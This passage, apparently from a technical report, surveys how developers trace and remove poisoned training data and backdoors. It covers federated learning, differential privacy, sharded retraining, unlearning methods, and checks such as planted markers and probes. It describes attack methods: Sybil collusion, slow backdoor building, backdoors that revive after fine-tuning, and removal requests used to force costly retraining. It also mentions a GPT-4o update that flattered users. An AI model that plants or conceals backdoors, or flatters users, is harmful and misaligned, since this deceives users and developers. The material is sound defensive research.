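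VeilFL's limits are more serious than its overhead. It assumes that the servers follow the rules and don't collude, and that nobody registers Sybil accounts or shares credentials. With a threshold of three faults, an attacker with 100 credentials could commit two faults with each, or 200 in total, without being identified. The system also never flags a harmful update that is within the size limit, so a client can slowly build up a backdoor without being caught.

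VeilFL also provides no list of contributions to remove. The rejected updates never entered the model, and the client's accepted updates stay anonymous even after the second committee has identified the client. Contributor identifiers let a developer use one bad record to find everything else from the same source, but VeilFL is designed to prevent this.

### Limiting everyone's influence instead

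Differential privacy takes a different approach by limiting the influence of every user, honest or not, so that the operator doesn't have to find the guilty ones. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, describe the usual method. In each round, the server shrinks any update larger than a limit S and adds random noise to the sum:

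wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + (1/m) · (Σᵢ Clip(gᵢ, S) + noise)

where m is the number of users in the round. The amount of noise is proportional to S, so it can hide the presence or absence of any one update.

User-level differential privacy guarantees that, for any set E of possible models,

P(model in E with the user) ≤ e^ε · P(model in E without the user) + δ

The same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If E is the set of models with a certain backdoor, the formula limits how much a single user can raise the chance that training produces a model with that backdoor. This limit applies to any method of attack and requires no evidence about which users are hostile.

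The guarantee weakens quickly when users collude. For k users, ε becomes k · ε. In this table, ε is 1, the chance of a harmful model without the attackers is 0.1 percent, and δ is left out for simplicity:

| Colluding accounts | Factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 10 | About 22,000 | 100%, so no protection |

With ten accounts, the allowance δ also becomes about 12,800 times as large, so a δ of one in 100,000 grows to 13 percentage points. The guarantee then no longer rules out that the ten accounts will succeed, but they may still fail.

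To keep the factor at 2.7, the operator would need an ε of 0.1 for ten colluders and 0.004 for 250. Both require more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy helped them guarantee that an attack would not change a model's predictions, but very strong privacy could weaken that guarantee, probably because it made the model worse.

Differential privacy suits systems with many users and few attackers. It also reduces the need for individual withdrawals, since no one's data has much effect on the model. But it limits useful, unusual contributions as well as harmful ones. The system still needs to recognize contributors, because one person could get around a per-user limit by registering as ten users.

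Secure aggregation creates a further problem for this method because the server can't see individual updates. Each phone has to shrink its own update, and a malicious phone can skip that step. A check like PINE can enforce the size limit without revealing the update.

### What deployed systems use in 2026

Gboard previously combined secure aggregation with differential privacy. Its new system processes encrypted uploads in protected hardware, so it still uses differential privacy but no longer needs secure aggregation's masks. Daly and colleagues compared an English model from the new system with the production model in a live test with 3.5 million devices per group. People typed about equally well with both, but the new model's privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model.

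By a standard conversion, 0.215 corresponds to an ε of at most about 3.7 if δ is one in a million. That may be reasonable protection for one person's typing, but it is a weak guarantee against poisoning because it would allow a single device to make a harmful outcome about 39 times as likely.

Google also uses protected hardware to study how people use generative AI. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system applies differential privacy to all the results it releases. Meta has described a federated system that combines phones' updates inside enclaves. According to Rothblum and colleagues, organizations have also deployed the two-server approach behind PINE, and it is the basis of a draft internet standard. VeilFL is still a prototype.

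Gboard's new system could in principle support tracing, because the encrypted training data stays on Google's servers for a while, but the time is short. In an example by Daly and colleagues, the decryption keys last 30 days. If Google collects uploads for six days, 24 days remain for training, and the English model took three weeks in total. If someone discovered a backdoor two months later, they could not trace it to an upload.

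Only published programs can decrypt the uploads, so Google would also have to publish a tracing program in advance, before anyone knows which behavior it will have to trace. The program could take the bad output as an input later, but it would need strict limits on what it reveals. Otherwise an operator could use it to find out who typed a particular phrase.

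## Removing the records and checking the result

After finding the harmful records, the developer still has to undo their effect on the model's weights. The surest way is to retrain the model without those records. Other methods repeat only part of the training, or adjust the finished weights without retraining.

| Method | Guarantee for the records on the list | What the developer must have kept |
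|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | They had no part in the new model | The dataset, with an identifier for each record |
| Rollback | The same, if the checkpoint is older than the first bad record | Checkpoints, and the order in which training used the records |
| Sharded training | The same, if the system worked this way from the start | The shard of every record, and saved versions of each shard's model |
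| Approximate unlearning | Usually none | The bad records, and in most cases the rest of the data |

### Retraining and rollback

Full retraining guarantees removal only for the records on the list. If the list is incomplete, the remaining poisoned records can recreate the backdoor, as Goel and colleagues found. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, got the same result after poisoning 1 percent of the images in CIFAR-10. When they removed a tenth of the poisoned images and retrained, three different backdoors still worked 76 to 100 percent of the time.

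A developer can save work by returning to a checkpoint from before the first bad record and repeating only the training that came after. This helps most when the bad records entered late in training. If the shop built its chatbot by fine-tuning a general language model on customers' conversations, it can return to the general model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Returning to a checkpoint saves little when the bad records are scattered through pretraining.

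An exact replay also requires deciding how to handle the gaps that removed records leave. If one record in a batch of four is on the removal list, Abdullah X keeps its place in the batch but gives it a weight of zero, so the other three records stay together and training uses the same random seed. A developer could instead move the next record up, which changes all the later batches. On a model with 160 million parameters, these two procedures produced different model weights from the same remaining data. Either is a legitimate way to remove the bad records, but an auditor can check for an exact match only if the developer has specified which one it used.

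When Abdullah X removed 1 percent of the records, all from late in the run, the replay covered 41 percent of the training steps. Removing a random 5 percent meant replaying the run from the beginning. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, that replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

It might seem simpler to save the change in the weights from every batch and subtract the changes from batches that contained bad records. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) points out that such a log grows with the number of steps times the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, stored at 4 bytes each, half a million steps would take

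500,000 × 4 gigabytes = 2 petabytes

and the result would still be only approximate, because the later changes also depended on the bad records. *Revisiting the Past* proposes a method that uses a few ordinary checkpoints instead. It needs no preparation during training, so it also works on existing models such as OLMo, but it doesn't guarantee that the result matches retraining.

### Sharded training

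Sharded training limits in advance how much of a model any one record can affect. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, SISA, in *Machine Unlearning*, a different paper from the survey of that title by Wang and colleagues. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the dataset into shards and puts each record in only one of them.
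2. It trains a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. It adds each shard's data in several slices and saves the model before adding the next slice.
4. When a user asks for a prediction, all the models vote.

To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the version saved before training on that record's slice. With 20 shards, removing one record takes at most a twentieth of the work of full retraining. For the same total training time, slicing speeds up the removal of a single record by a factor of only 1.5 at most, and this benefit disappears when many records must be removed.

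The saving from sharding also shrinks quickly as the list grows. If the developer places N records in S shards at random and later removes K of them together, the expected number of records it must train on again is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

Suppose the shop has a million conversations in 20 shards and wants to remove 250. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 3 in a million, so the shop has to retrain practically everything. It can avoid this by keeping each contributor's records in one shard.

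| How the 250 bad conversations reached the shards | Shards to retrain | Conversations to train on again |
|---|---|---|
| Placed at random | 20 | About 999,750 |
| Placed by contributor, all from one account | 1 | 49,750 |
| Placed by contributor, from 20 accounts | About 13 | About 641,000 |
| Placed by contributor, from 250 accounts | 20 | About 999,750 |

The shop can place records this way only if it knows each record's contributor before training starts. An attacker with many Sybil accounts removes the benefit, unless the shop can tell which accounts are likely to submit harmful data. Bourtoule and colleagues tried grouping data by the probability of a later removal request, which reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.4 percent. A developer could similarly put data from new and unverified accounts in a few separate shards.

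Sharding may also weaken the attack. If all 250 poisoned conversations are in one shard, the backdoor can affect only one of the 20 models' votes. If they are spread evenly, each model trains on only 12 or 13 of them, which may be too few for it to learn the backdoor.

The main drawback of sharding is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data. On simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points with over 20 shards. On ImageNet, a single model had the right answer among its top five guesses 92.9 percent of the time, and sharding reduced this by an average of 16 points. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes cut the loss to 12 points. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports much smaller losses on an easier task, judging whether a movie review is positive. Going from 5 to 200 shards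 lowered accuracy from 80.7 to 78.6 percent and made retraining one shard more than 50 times as fast. Removing data also lowers accuracy. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025), a sharded system's accuracy fell steadily as the share of deleted data rose from 5 to 30 percent, while a fully retrained model's accuracy hardly changed.

For large language models, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls methods like SISA rarely practical because they require special training software and much more storage. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that all the models also have to run for every answer, so a chatbot built from 20 full-size models would need about 20 times as much computation per answer. Sharding only the fine-tuning data is more realistic, though the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model trained on public images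 and used ten shards for the new task, accuracy fell by about 4 points.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model with a similar structure. Each data owner trains a separate module alongside a shared public model, and the developer can switch off any module without retraining. This would make it easy to drop one publisher's data. But if an owner's data came from thousands of users, the owner would have to retrain the module to remove one user's data.

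### Models that allow exact subtraction

Some simple models let a developer subtract a record exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a fixed program to turn each image into a list of numbers φ, then calculate the weights W that best predict the labels y:

G = Σ φφᵀ, B = Σ φyᵀ, W = (G + λI)⁻¹ B

where λ is a constant that keeps the weights small and I is the identity matrix. The data affects W only through the sums G and B. Removing an image means subtracting its terms and calculating W again. The method also handles later steps in which the software chooses λ and labels some of its own training data. It matched full retraining in all 2,400 removal requests that the researchers tested, apart from rounding errors.

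With features designed entirely by hand, the classifier labeled only 49 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With features from a large public model it reached 98 percent, but the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to train that model. A company could use this approach for a spam filter or a fraud detector, but not for a chatbot, whose weights have no such exact formula.

### Eight repairs with every poisoned record supplied

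Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods under favorable conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10 percent of the computation used for the original training. None undid all the attacks.

The researchers poisoned between 1.5 and 2.5 percent of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model that they had fine-tuned to judge movie reviews. One attack lowered the image classifier's accuracy in general. With 1,250 of 50,000 images poisoned, the repairs had these results:

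| Repair | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to imitate its old self only on clean data | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned data | 10%, the same as guessing |
| Full retraining | 89.2% |

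Pawelczyk and colleagues say SCRUB completely failed against this attack, which seems too harsh for a gain of over 14 points. But success against one attack didn't carry over to others. Continued training on clean data, the best repair in the table, usually failed when the attacker wanted the model to misclassify particular images. Gradient ascent, the worst repair, weakened that targeted attack on the image classifier but failed against a backdoor in GPT-2. *MUBox* compares 23 methods, including winners of unlearning competitions, and also finds that their success against poisoning depends heavily on the type of attack.

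Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned records move the weights much farther than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing them takes more steps than a cheap repair allows. Poison also moves the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects. Suppose it changed a model's two weights by (0, 3), while the clean data produces a gradient of (2, 0). The similarity of the two directions is

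(0 × 2 + 3 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 0

Training on clean data then changes only the first weight and leaves the second damaged. The researchers confirmed both patterns in simple classifiers, where they could calculate the correct repair, but not in whole neural networks.

### Why gradient ascent is unreliable

Gradient ascent uses the poisoned records themselves. It reverses the usual training step and moves the weights in the direction that raises the error on the forget set:

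θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · ∇ℓ(forget set; θₜ)

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, tested this on image classifiers, alone and combined with ordinary training on the remaining data. They compared the predictions of 100 repaired models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most repairs either changed the model very little or ruined it. Removing ten random images sometimes appeared to work, but only with the right step size and stopping point, which a developer can't know without a retrained model to compare against.

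The underlying problem is that the records to forget resemble the records to keep. For a randomly chosen forget set F, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that a retrained model's accuracy on F is close to its accuracy on new data:

P(difference ≥ d) ≤ 2e^(−2|F|d²)

With 1,000 forgotten images, the chance of a difference of 5 points or more is at most 1.3 percent. Gradient ascent drives accuracy on those images toward zero, which moves the model away from the retrained one. This objection is weaker for records with false labels, because a retrained model should disagree with those labels. But even then, the poisoned records share features with clean ones.

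The paper's formulas for a simple classifier show how ascent can move a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are in the forget set, and a certain feature appears in 105 records, five of them in the forget set. With a penalty of 0.1 on large weights, the classifier gives the feature a weight of 0.585. Retraining without the forget set would raise the weight to 0.606, because the feature is slightly more common in the remaining data. Ascent combined with ordinary training lowers it toward 0.407, because ascent works against the five forget-set records that have the feature. Leaving the classifier alone would be better, since its original weight is closer to the retrained one.

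A careful developer can at least prevent gradient ascent from ruining the model. Thota and Nilizadeh used it to repair their summarization models in 2026, taking at most 50 steps, each a tenth of the size used in fine-tuning. After every tenth step, they tested the model on 500 clean examples and restored the previous version if quality had fallen below 95 percent of the original. The score for overlap with reference summaries fell by less than 0.006. The summaries therefore stayed good, but a repair that barely changed the model would also pass this test.

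### Backdoors that a repair only hides

Some newer repairs do very well when judged by the model's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the directions in which a layer of the network responds differently to known poisoned images and clean ones, then removed those directions from the layer's weights. With only a tenth of the poisoned images known, this lowered the success rates of the three backdoors to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent and reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A simplified version of SalUn, an earlier method, lowered the success rates to 1.4 percent or less.

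The backdoors were still inside the models. In one test, the researchers edited the last layer, then trained the model for a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images. The backdoors again worked 76 to 100 percent of the time. After the same step on a model that had never been trained on poisoned images, they worked only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Training a new last layer on a network repaired with SalUn brought the attacks' success rate back to 79 to 100 percent.

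A hidden backdoor matters most when training continues. If the shop repairs its chatbot this way and then fine-tunes it on new conversations, a few poisoned conversations that the shop missed could immediately restore the behavior. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that their edit is not a defense, and they did not test any language models.

### Repairs with little or no provenance

A developer can make some repairs without knowing who contributed the harmful data. The simplest is to restore an older version of the model, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. This only requires a copy saved before the harm, but the developer loses every improvement made since then. The problem may return if the developer trains the next version on the same data.

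*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improves Selective Synaptic Dampening, which can remove a backdoor from an image classifier when the developer has identified a tenth of the poisoned records. The new version is less sensitive to extreme values when estimating which weights matter to the poison, so it shrinks fewer of the wrong weights. It sets the strength of the repair by measuring how the known poisoned images lose their effect, then makes the repair slightly stronger to allow for the unknown ones.

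The researchers tested lists that ranged from a single poisoned image to all of them. On average, *Potion* restored the correct answer for 93.7 percent of images with the trigger, compared with 83.4 percent for the older method and 40.7 percent for retraining without the known images. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the older method. This is strong evidence that a model can sometimes be repaired without provenance records. However, the developer needs at least one confirmed example and most of the training data, and has to assume that the unknown examples use the same trigger. The scores are also based only on the model's outputs, so some effect of the poisoning could remain undetected.

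Trigger reconstruction requires no poisoned records. For each class, the software searches for the smallest pattern that makes an image classifier assign any image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, that pattern probably approximates a trigger. The developer then adds the pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them so that it learns to ignore the pattern. The search works best for small, fixed marks and can miss triggers that cover the whole image or change from image to image. Text triggers are even harder to find because there are so many possible phrases and a language model has no short list of classes to check.

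Fine-tuning on clean data requires only that the developer has enough data it can trust. In tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, it could repair a general loss of accuracy but often failed to remove targeted attacks. This makes it poorly suited to the usual threat, because an attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally otherwise.

Newatia and colleagues developed RELOAD, which works without the text of the forget set. At the end of training, the developer saves the gradient for the entire dataset. After deleting some records, it computes the gradient for the rest and subtracts:

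∇ℓ(deleted records) = ∇ℓ(all records) − ∇ℓ(remaining records)

If the saved gradient for all the records is (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient for the remaining records is (−0.4, 0.1), the difference, (0.6, 0), comes from the deleted records. RELOAD takes one ascent step in that direction, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to the deleted data, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining records. On the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, it removed facts about invented people in under 8 minutes and changed less than 7 percent of the weights.

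Saving the gradient of a user's data lets a company delete the data immediately instead of storing it until the next repair. The company still needs provenance, because someone must decide which records to delete. If it has deleted the poisoned text without saving a gradient, it can't use this method.

### How to check a repair

The best comparison is a control model trained from scratch without the forget set. A repaired model should behave like the control, which may still get some of the removed data right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained image classifiers to forget the digit 3, and compared each with five control models that had never seen a 3. The controls could still partly tell 3s from other digits, because the digits share some shapes. Training several controls with different random seeds shows how much variation to expect.

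Training a control takes as much compute as the retraining that the developer wanted to avoid. The developer can use a smaller model to choose a repair method, but success on the small model doesn't prove that the method works on the large one. The control is also trained on any poisoned records missing from the list. If the developer found only half of them, the repaired model and its control may match perfectly while both have a working backdoor.

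The developer therefore also needs to test for the behavior itself. If it knows the trigger, it can compare the model's responses with and without it. A few successful tests prove little. If a backdoor works 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing it in none of 300 independent attempts is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

so a developer needs about 300 clean results to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent. It should also vary the inputs. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) finds that a repaired classifier can recognize slightly altered versions of forgotten images more often than a retrained one does, even when the two models seem equivalent by the usual standard.

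More basically, output tests cannot show that the information is gone from a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model, another can have exactly the same outputs and still hold all the information from before the repair. The second model keeps the old features in a hidden layer but multiplies them by zero before the output. For example, deleting the output for the digit 3 gives zero accuracy on 3s but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. The researchers therefore train small classifiers, called probes, on each layer to see what information it contains. A probe score far above the controls' suggests that the repair hid the data, and one far below suggests that it erased too much. None of the approximate methods matched the controls on every probe.

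Many studies check the result with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. The basic attack guesses "yes" if the model's error on the record is low. This attack is often too weak to detect records that are still there, so if it does no better than chance after a repair, that doesn't show that the data is gone. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that most repairs looked good by this measure but failed a more sensitive test.

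Their test plants markers in advance. The researchers added random noise ξ to some training images, too faint to see, and kept a copy of the noise. After the repair, they computed for each original image

I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

where g shows how the model's error would change with each pixel, and ε is the strength of the noise. If the noise had no influence on the model, the values of I follow a bell curve centered on zero with a width of 1. If the model still carries a trace of the marked images, the curve shifts upward.

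Averaging many markers makes even a small shift detectable. Suppose the average shift is 0.1. On a single image, a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would detect this shift only 1.3 percent of the time, which makes it almost useless. With 750 independent markers, the chance of an average that high would be about 0.3 percent if the model retained no trace of them. None of the eight repairs completely removed the markers across the tests.

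The markers only measure the removal of marked records, so they can't show whether an attacker's records are gone. A developer could still use them to test its planned removal method by marking some harmless records, removing them, and looking for traces. It has to plant the markers and save the noise before training. *Position* (2026) recommends using poisoning itself as a test because a model can stop repeating a text and still behave the way the text taught it to.

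Only evidence from the training process can support the strict claim that a model was never trained on certain records. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that authorities could inspect the code of a sharded system. Abdullah X publishes hashes of the training plan, the reduced dataset and the final model, and suggests adding outside confirmation in practice.

### Removal requests as an attack

Anyone who can demand a removal can try to make it require more computation. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes such an attack on certified removal, which combines quick approximate updates with a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise during training to hide small errors and keeps a running upper bound on the total error. When that bound exceeds what the noise can hide, the software retrains the model from scratch.

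The attacker makes small changes to their own data before submitting it, chosen so that its removal will add as much as possible to the error limit. Later they ask for it back. In the research that Marchant and colleagues build on, retraining took about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. If an update takes one second and one removal in 10,000 triggers retraining, the average cost is

1 + 1,000 / 10,000 = 1.1 seconds

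If the attacker can trigger retraining with every tenth request, the time rises to 101 seconds. The attack works best when the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the other users' data, but Marchant and colleagues also studied an attacker who knows only the model's design and has similar data. They tested simple linear models, so the results don't directly apply to chatbots.

Sharded training has the same weakness even when the attacker's data is ordinary. If an attacker opens 60 Sybil accounts and submits one record from each, withdrawing all of them would force a developer with 20 shards to retrain 19 on average. Keeping each contributor's records in one shard doesn't help because every account counts as a separate contributor. The developer can process requests in batches, so that all 60 take no more computation than one full retraining, but honest users then wait longer, and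 the GDPR requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay".

Removing records can also reveal who asked for the removal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to identify removed records by comparing models before and after exact removal. For batches of 250, their comparison scored a removed record higher than one that was never in the data 89 to 98 percent of the time. Someone who already has a copy of a person's text could use this method to learn that the person withdrew it. The attacker needs both versions of the model, so the risk is greater for anyone who publishes model weights than for a company that offers only a chat window.

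### The cleaning of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of links to billions of online images with their captions, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that some links led to images of child sexual abuse. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* concludes that the generators had trained directly on such material. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), the researchers found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed about a third.

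The dataset went offline, and on August 30, 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION's partners, including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied lists of links and image hashes. LAION compared the dataset with these lists and removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. It didn't need to know who had posted the images, because the links and hashes were enough to identify them.

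The new list had no effect on models trained with the old one. The Stanford researchers advised people who held copies of the data to delete or clean them. They also advised that distribution of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures be "ceased where feasible", according to Courthouse News. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, later took version 1.5 down from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). This made the model harder to obtain but didn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

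To tell which of the 2,236 links contributed to its own model, a developer would need a log of its downloads and filtering as well as the two versions of the list. The model's training data depends on which links still worked on the day of the download and which images the developer then filtered out.
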